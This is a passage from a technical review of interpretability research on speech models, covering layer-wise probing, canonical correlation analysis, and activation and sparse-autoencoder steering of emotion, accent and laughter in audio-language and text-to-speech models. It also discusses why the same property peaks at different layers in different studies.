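It is less certain that gender persists through the layers than the table suggests. The text gives a score of 0.998 at the last layer, but the near-peak range ends at layer 33, so either the score dipped after that layer or one of the figures is wrong. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports that gender, accent, emotion and pitch all become harder to read across layers 10 to 25 of the same model. It also reports that, on questions about differences in pitch, a probe at layer 4 was right 97.9% of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

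### Reading the position where the answer begins

Most of these probes average over the audio positions, but the language model produces its answer from the vector at the last position in the prompt. Self-attention has to move the relevant information to that position, so a property can become harder to read at the audio positions and still be available for the answer. *AudioLens* (2025) examined the last position in three audio-language models and found that information about the speaker and other sounds generally increased with depth, though with sharp drops at some layers.

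Mild frustration was only weakly detectable at the answer position in the two models probed by Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. Probe accuracy was 0.67 and 0.69 in the encoder but 0.61 and 0.54 at the answer position, with chance at 0.5. The recordings came from a synthesiser reading 353 tasks in a neutral and a frustrated voice. When the wording was neutral, eight models labelled at most 3.1% of the frustrated recordings as frustrated. People judged a sample of neutral and frustrated recordings correctly 65.3% of the time. Seven of the models detected acted anger in 73 to 100% of recordings, so they could use tone of voice in at least some cases.

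Stronger contrasts reach the answer position but still have little effect. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four models on recordings with the same or nearly the same words, spoken as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. A logit lens at the answer position separated the categories well in eight of the 11 combinations of model and corpus (AUROC of 0.81 or more). But DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every recording, even though a linear probe separated its vectors for questions and statements perfectly. The logit lens separated the categories poorly in the other three combinations, all tests of emotion. Two involved Phi-4-multimodal, whose encoder passed on little information about emotion, and one involved Qwen2.5-Omni.

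### From reading to intervening

A probe finds a direction that predicts a property, but its training doesn't involve the rest of the model. Suppose a layer's vector is $h + s\,v$, where $s$ is the strength of a speaking style and $v$ its direction. A later layer that multiplies this vector by $W$ computes

$$W(h + s\,v) = Wh + s\,Wv$$

If $Wv = 0$, and the same holds wherever the model reads this vector, the answer is identical for every value of $s$, even though a probe could still recover $s$ perfectly. To find out whether the answer depends on $v$, a researcher has to change $s$ inside the model and check whether the answer changes. Playing the same sentence in two styles shows whether the voice affects the answer, but it doesn't identify the representation responsible.

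Peng and Nuchged made such a change at the answer position, in the layer where the logit lens worked best. They subtracted the average vector of one class from that of the other and added multiples of the difference. The answers shifted in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry recordings labelled angry rose from 37% to 100%, but the model also labelled some neutral recordings angry. They used the same vector for every recording, so the change pushed the model towards one answer without making it more sensitive to the voice.

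They also replaced the whole vector with one from a recording of the opposite class, and the answers again shifted as expected. This method uses naturally occurring vectors, though it may carry over other differences between the two recordings. Both experiments show that the answer can depend on information in this layer, but not that the unaltered model relies on it much. The model's mostly unchanged answers suggest that it doesn't.

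### Laughter, emotion and accent in synthetic speech

Listeners can hear the effect of an intervention in a text-to-speech model. Koriagin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Theirs had 16,384 features, with about 50 active at a time. They raised or lowered one feature at layer 20 of CosyVoice3, converted the result back into an ordinary vector and ran the rest of the model.

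Raising a feature linked to laughter increased a separate classifier's estimated probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Changing another feature moved the estimated probability of a male voice from 0.63 to 0.94 in one direction and to 0.06 in the other. Changing a third lengthened the voiced speech from 4.0 seconds to 10.6 or shortened it to 2.8.

The study reported probe results for emotion and accent, but no steering results. The probes were almost perfect from layer 8 onward, though they may partly have been detecting the corpus or, for two of the accents, a single speaker. The steering evidence for emotion and accent comes from other studies.

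Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, changed six features at once in IndexTTS2. Twenty listeners rated how accurately the speech expressed the intended emotion, on a scale from 0 to 5. Changing the chosen features scored 3.22, compared with 3.10 for using an ordinary difference between average vectors and 1.82 for changing six random features. For anger, an automatic similarity score barely separated the chosen features from the random ones (0.912 against 0.892), so the listeners' ratings are more convincing.

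An emotion that a probe can identify may still be hard to produce. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, worked with Moshi, a model that can process speech while it is talking. Linear probes distinguished anger, happiness and surprise with about 68% accuracy at layer 24, against 33% for guessing. Kuli then added the average difference between each emotion and neutral speech at three layers, and an emotion classifier scored the output:

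| Intended emotion | Probability of that emotion | Probability of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.328 |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.463 |
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.037 |

Random vectors of the same size had little effect, so the directions did influence the emotion, but they often produced a different emotion from the one intended. The differences between neutral speech and anger, happiness or surprise point in similar directions, perhaps because all three emotions are high in arousal. A probe can separate anger from happiness without using what they share, while each emotion's difference from neutral speech includes all of it. Removing half of the shared part made anger more probable than happiness (0.288 against 0.162), but removing all of it reduced the probability of anger to 0.016.

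Accent can be changed more reliably. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, steered Qwen3-TTS away from the average difference between Mandarin-accented and American speech. They first altered the pitch and resonances of most of the reference recordings so the difference would capture less of the individual voices. Changing layer 15 of 28 in the larger model reduced the share of output that a classifier labelled as Mandarin-accented from 84% to 9%, but similarity to the original speaker's voice also fell, from 0.84 to 0.76. Middle layers gave the best compromise between removing the accent and keeping the voice.

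Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, intervened in Qwen2-Audio's encoder to improve transcription. Moving accented speech towards standard English worked best at layers 15 to 19 of 32, had little effect at lower layers and caused many more errors at layer 31. For Scottish speakers, the word error rate fell from 26.7% to 6.8%. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried every layer at four strengths on the same 200 or so recordings. The intervention moved accented speech furthest towards standard speech in the projector's output from layer 21 onward, so the layers where it changed the representation most were not those where it helped transcription most.

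## Why the same property peaks at different layers

One study of WavLM Base found layer 4 best for detecting fake speech, while another found layer 11 best. Accent peaks much later in Whisper than in HuBERT-Large. Some of these differences arise because the encoders were trained on different tasks. Others come from the researchers' methods, which differ in the size of the probe, the way it combines frames and layers, and the scale used for depth.

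### Canonical correlation analysis

In their 2021 study of wav2vec 2.0, Pasad and colleagues avoided trained classifiers and relied largely on canonical correlation analysis. The method takes pairs of vectors, such as a layer's vector $x$ for a stretch of speech and the spectrogram $y$ of the same stretch. It then finds the weights $v$ and $w$ that make two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

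$$(v_1, w_1) = \arg\max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^\top x,\ w^\top y)$$

It repeats this with new weights whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier sums. The final score is a weighted average of the correlations, with a maximum of 1.

For phones or words, $y$ can be a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the correct label. The method is then closely related to a linear probe, since both find weighted sums that separate the classes. But this method has an exact solution, and multiplying all of a layer's vectors by a constant barely changes its score.

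In wav2vec 2.0, information about phones and words is highest in the middle layers, and the top layers become more like the input again. *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to 11 models. In HuBERT and WavLM, phone and word information is concentrated in the higher layers and stays high through the last layer. The vectors of an untrained network hardly changed from layer to layer, so these patterns come from training.

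### Training targets and the upper layers

The main losses of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have the same form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_{c'})/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the model's output for a hidden frame, $e_c$ is the vector of the correct target, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The set $C$ contains every cluster in HuBERT, but only the correct target and the 100 distractors in wav2vec 2.0.

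Minimising the loss brings the output closer to the target, so the upper layers have to encode whatever distinguishes one target from another. The targets in wav2vec 2.0 come from the convolutional output and describe only local sound, while HuBERT's final targets come from middle-layer vectors that already reflect phones. Whisper's decoder gets the speech only through the encoder's last layer, so that layer has to contain the information the decoder needs to produce the words.

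HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in both the targets and the set $C$, so comparing the published models can't show which of the two matters. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated them by training HuBERT-Base with each loss on each of two kinds of target. They then measured canonical correlations with words and speakers:

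| | Targets from MFCC clusters | Targets from an earlier model's layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest word score | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Highest word score | about 0.60 | about 0.66 |
| Word score in the last layers | Falls almost to its starting level | Falls much less |
| Speaker score in the last layers | At its highest | Drops clearly |

Changing the loss made no comparable difference. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for twice as many updates still resembled the models with MFCC targets, so extra training doesn't explain HuBERT's pattern. A third round of clustering raised the word scores again and further lowered the speaker scores in the last layers.

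Tanibata and colleagues found the same effect with phone probes. After 250,000 updates, the best layer for phones was 5 in a HuBERT model with MFCC targets and 9 in one with the refined targets, a difference of a third of the network. Relative pitch showed no such shift, so changing the targets can move the peak for one property without moving it for another.

### The top of wav2vec 2.0

A low probing score in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 doesn't always mean the information is missing. During training, the model is scored only on masked frames, but researchers normally probe it on complete recordings. When Pasad and colleagues masked frames and examined only those, phone and word information increased in the last two layers and decreased in the others.

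The numerical scale of the vectors can also hinder probing. Yang and colleagues report that layer 24 of the larger version produces much smaller numbers than the other layers. In the 11-model comparison, Pasad and colleagues could not train speech recognisers successfully on layers 22 and 24, even though these layers had a reasonable phone score of 0.6. They attribute such gaps to modelling and optimisation. Small vectors are one possible cause, and they would hardly affect canonical correlation.

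*InsideSSL* also found an abrupt change near the top. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda measured how evenly a layer's vectors spread over different directions. With the frames of a recording as the rows of a matrix $Z$, and $\lambda_r$ as the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ divided by their sum, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_r \lambda_r \log \lambda_r$$

In most models, entropy scaled to a maximum of 1 stayed between about 0.75 and 0.82. In wav2vec 2.0-Base, it dropped sharply at layer 11, almost to the level of a spectrogram. Decoders trained to reconstruct speech from other layers also stopped working well at layer 11.

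The researchers interpret the collapse as compression, but the entropy formula doesn't subtract the average vector. If every frame contained the same large vector, one eigenvalue would dominate and entropy would be low, even if the frames still differed in useful ways. A linear probe could cancel that shared vector with its offset. The collapse therefore shows that the format of the vectors changes, but finding out what they still contain requires a probe.

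### Fine-tuning for transcription

Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 on transcripts stops the representations in its upper layers from becoming more like the input again. Pasad and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the top layers most. In the 24-layer model, it increased word information in layers 19 to 24 but did not always increase phone information.

They concluded that the pretrained top layers might be a poor starting point for transcription and tried replacing those layers' weights with random ones before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the top three layers lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With one or ten hours, resetting only the top layer lowered the error rate by half a percentage point or less.

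Fine-tuning on more transcribed speech seems to change the upper layers further without affecting many more layers. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda compared versions of data2vec fine-tuned on 10 minutes, 100 hours and 960 hours. They measured curvature, the average angle between one frame-to-frame step and the next. Curvature was nearly the same in all three versions up to layer 8 and differed from layer 9 onwards.

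Fine-tuning may also explain a disagreement about data2vec. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda place its phone peak at layer 4. Mohamed and colleagues place it in the late middle layers, but they may have used a version already fine-tuned for transcription.

### Encoders trained to recognise speakers

*What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2024) compares HuBERT and WavLM with two versions of ECAPA-TDNN, one trained on speaker labels and the other trained without labels to give similar outputs for differently distorted excerpts of the same recording.

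| Encoder | Speaker accuracy | Phone error | Intent accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM-Large | 92.9% | 4.3% | 98.7% | 69.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, with speaker labels | 98.5% | 34.1% | 84.1% | 60.4% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, without speaker labels | 97.6% | 33.8% | 88.5% | 59.8% |

For phones, both speaker models had their largest learned weight on the first block, while WavLM's weights were larger on later layers. Ashihara and colleagues conclude that speaker models process speech in the reverse order, separating out the phones early. Learned weights are weak evidence for this, but a direct comparison using centered kernel alignment also supports it. The first block of each speaker model was most similar to WavLM's early layers, and WavLM's layers 13 to 22 were not closely similar to any part of either speaker model.

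The speaker models are also much smaller than WavLM and have a different design, so their training isn't the only possible cause. Comparing the two speaker models with each other leaves fewer possible explanations because they share an architecture and training data. The two models were similar in their first and last layers but much less so in between. Models can therefore reach similar final representations through different intermediate ones, which is another reason not to expect a property to peak at the same depth in both.

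### Conformers and Whisper

*Categorize Early, Integrate Late* attributes differences in depth to architecture. It compares 17 transformers with seven Conformers, which add a convolution to every layer. On average, its probes identified phones best at 21% of depth in the Conformers and 49% in the transformers. However, 12 of the 17 transformers are versions of Whisper. Averaging the paper's results for individual models separately gives a different picture:

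| Encoders | Gender | Accent | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Conformers | 16% | 35% | 21% |
| 4 self-supervised transformers | 12% | 36% | 17% |
| 12 versions of Whisper | 34% | 67% | 57% |

The remaining transformer is Phi-4-multimodal. The self-supervised transformers peak about as early as the Conformers, so the transformers' late average peak comes mainly from Whisper. Training on transcripts can't fully explain Whisper's late peaks, since most of the Conformers are also speech recognisers. Twelve versions of one model aren't enough to tell whether the cause is Whisper's architecture, its training data or something else about it.

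The phone results also look unreliable. They show HuBERT-Large peaking at layer 0, which conflicts with the canonical correlations. They also show Whisper-large peaking at 25% of depth but Whisper-large-v2, which has the same number of layers, peaking at 80%.

### Small and large probes

A more powerful probe can change which encoder looks best. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* tests nine encoders with two classifiers per task, each using a learned mixture of layers. For emotion, the classifiers were a linear one on averaged frames and an ECAPA-TDNN with more than seven million parameters. The rank correlation between the two classifiers' rankings of the encoders was 0.34 for emotion, 0.66 for intent and 0.97 for transcribing audiobooks. With nine encoders, a correlation below about 0.7 could be due to chance.

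All four large encoders recognised emotion better than their smaller counterparts with the linear classifier, but three of the four smaller ones did better with ECAPA-TDNN. The study recommends larger classifiers, partly because they also did better on recordings from other corpora. On emotional speech in languages other than English, three encoders averaged 32.2% accuracy with ECAPA-TDNN and 21.0% with the linear classifier, compared with 25% for guessing among the four emotions.

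This is a good argument for using a large classifier to build an emotion detector, but a weaker one for using it to locate emotion in an encoder. When ECAPA-TDNN received only a spectrogram, it reached 65.7% accuracy, close to the 67.7% that the linear classifier averaged on the encoders. A probe this powerful can compute from an early layer what the encoder computes only later, which would flatten the curve of accuracy across layers.

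Adding a small hidden layer to the probe has had less effect on where properties peak. Chi, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Audio ALBERT*, probed two six-layer speech models with no, one and two hidden layers. All three probes showed the same trend across layers for phones, although one model did better with the shallower probes and the other with the deeper ones. In HuBERT, Tanibata and colleagues found the best phone layer at 5 and then 9 with both linear and one-hidden-layer probes. For speaking style, Koduru and colleagues never gained more than 0.4 points from the hidden layer. A nearest-neighbour vote differs more from a linear probe, and Waheed and colleagues got a much steeper accent curve with it than with their neural network.

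A linear probe can still miss a property that depends on a combination of two others. Suppose one entry of a vector is +1 for positive words and −1 for negative ones, and another is +1 for a pleasant tone and −1 for an unpleasant one. When words and tone don't match, as in some sarcasm, the product of the two entries is −1. No weighted sum can separate the two matching combinations from the two mismatched ones, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right, while a probe with a small hidden layer can get all four. A low linear score would then mean only that the encoder hasn't combined the two cues by that layer.

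### Why learned weights and layer scores differ

Learned layer weights can be arbitrary even when training works perfectly. Take two layers with vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, mixed as

$$\tilde{h} = \alpha_1 h_1 + \alpha_2 h_2, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

If the layers are identical, then $\tilde{h} = h_1$ whatever the weights are. The weights usually come from a softmax, with $\alpha_1 = e^{a}/(e^{a}+e^{b})$, so training adjusts $a$ according to

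$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \alpha_1\alpha_2\, g^\top (h_1 - h_2)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixture. With identical layers this is zero, and the weights never move. They stay at 0.5 and 0.5 if they start there, or at 0.9 and 0.1 if they start there, although single-layer probes would give both layers the same score.

Ashihara and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in real encoders are usually the most similar, though they aren't identical. Small differences between them, or the starting values, can then determine how the weight is split between them.

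A layer with small vectors needs a large weight to contribute equally. With two layers, for example, one whose vectors are 100 times smaller than the other's needs a weight of 0.99. Yang and colleagues noticed that the last layer of wav2vec 2.0-Large had an extremely large weight, although they found little useful information there when they tested layers individually.

Even after the scales were equalised, the weights did not indicate the best layer for speaker identification in either wav2vec 2.0-Large or HuBERT-Large. Single-layer scores changed smoothly with depth, but the weights did not. Only one of the five tasks tested, removing noise from speech, had a strong positive rank correlation between weights and scores (0.71).

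A weighted mixture of layers can match any single layer by giving it all the weight. Yet for speaker identification with wav2vec 2.0-Base and HuBERT-Base, the best single layer beat the mixture. Unless that layer came out ahead by chance when the best one was picked, training did not find the best weights.

*Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* shows that a classifier's layer weights can have little effect on its accuracy. For emotion, the linear classifier put its weight on layers above the ninth in the 12-layer encoders, while ECAPA-TDNN spread its weight more widely or put it on lower layers. In the smaller data2vec, ECAPA-TDNN mainly used the first two layers. The researchers then retrained each classifier with the other's weights, using two versions each of data2vec and WavLM. The linear classifier's accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, so its preference for the upper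 layers is almost no evidence of where emotion is easiest to read. The swap affected ECAPA-TDNN more. It averaged 73.4% with its own weights and 68.6% with the linear classifier's.

### What averaging over time removes

Mean pooling discards the order of the frames and how much they vary, which can make a property peak later. Suppose each frame encodes only the pitch at that moment. A voice that rises steadily from 100 to 200 Hz then has the same average as one that falls steadily from 200 to 100 Hz. A probe on the average can tell them apart only at layers where self-attention has added the direction of the pitch change to individual frames. A classifier that processes the frames in order could tell them apart at layer 0, so the property could peak much earlier.

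Single-frame scores for speaker identity can rise with depth just because deeper layers combine information from more frames, as in the untrained networks that Mohamed and colleagues tested. Mean pooling averages the frames at every layer, so it largely removes the deeper layers' advantage.

Pooling could also help explain why two studies of wav2vec 2.0 disagree. Huo and Dunbar averaged each recording and found high speaker correlations in the last layers. Mohamed and colleagues used single frames and found accuracy in those layers below that of an untrained network. The last layers resemble the local sound again, so single frames vary a lot from one speech sound to the next, and averaging removes much of that variation. Fine-tuning may also have contributed to the disagreement. Pooling seems to matter less for phones, since Mohamed and colleagues' single-frame curves closely matched earlier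 ones based on averages over each phone.

### When fraction of depth misleads

For some properties, the peak falls at a similar fraction of depth in models of different sizes. In *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, accent peaks between 58% and 75% of depth in all 12 versions of Whisper, which range from 4 to 32 layers.

For properties that are easy to read from the sound itself, the layer number can be a better guide to where the peak falls than relative depth. Chiu and colleagues found that pitch peaked at layer 0 or 1 whether the encoder had 12, 24 or 48 layers. Speaker identity peaked at layer 4 of HuBERT-Base and layer 7 of HuBERT-XLarge. These layers are 33% and 15% of the way through their models, so the larger model's peak looks earlier even though it comes three layers later.

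The same fraction can also correspond to different stages of processing. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda tested how stable the vectors were when they added noise, shifted the pitch or masked parts of the recording. The two 12-layer versions of WavLM were already stable by the middle of the network, while the 24-layer version became most stable only in its final layers. Layer 0 also marks a different stage in different models, because the scale usually leaves out the convolutional blocks. It comes after seven of them in wav2vec 2.0 but after a single matrix multiplication in Gemma-4-12B.

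Some curves have two peaks. In the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 trained on about 60,000 hours of speech, Pasad and colleagues found that phone information was about equally high at layers 11, 18 and 19, with a dip between layers 11 and 18. A tiny change in the scores could move the reported peak from 46% of depth to 75% or more. The same architecture trained on 960 hours had no dip, so even encoders with the same number of layers may not be comparable layer by layer. Rahul and colleagues also report the earliest layer within one standard error of the best score, which would stay near layer 11 in a case like this.
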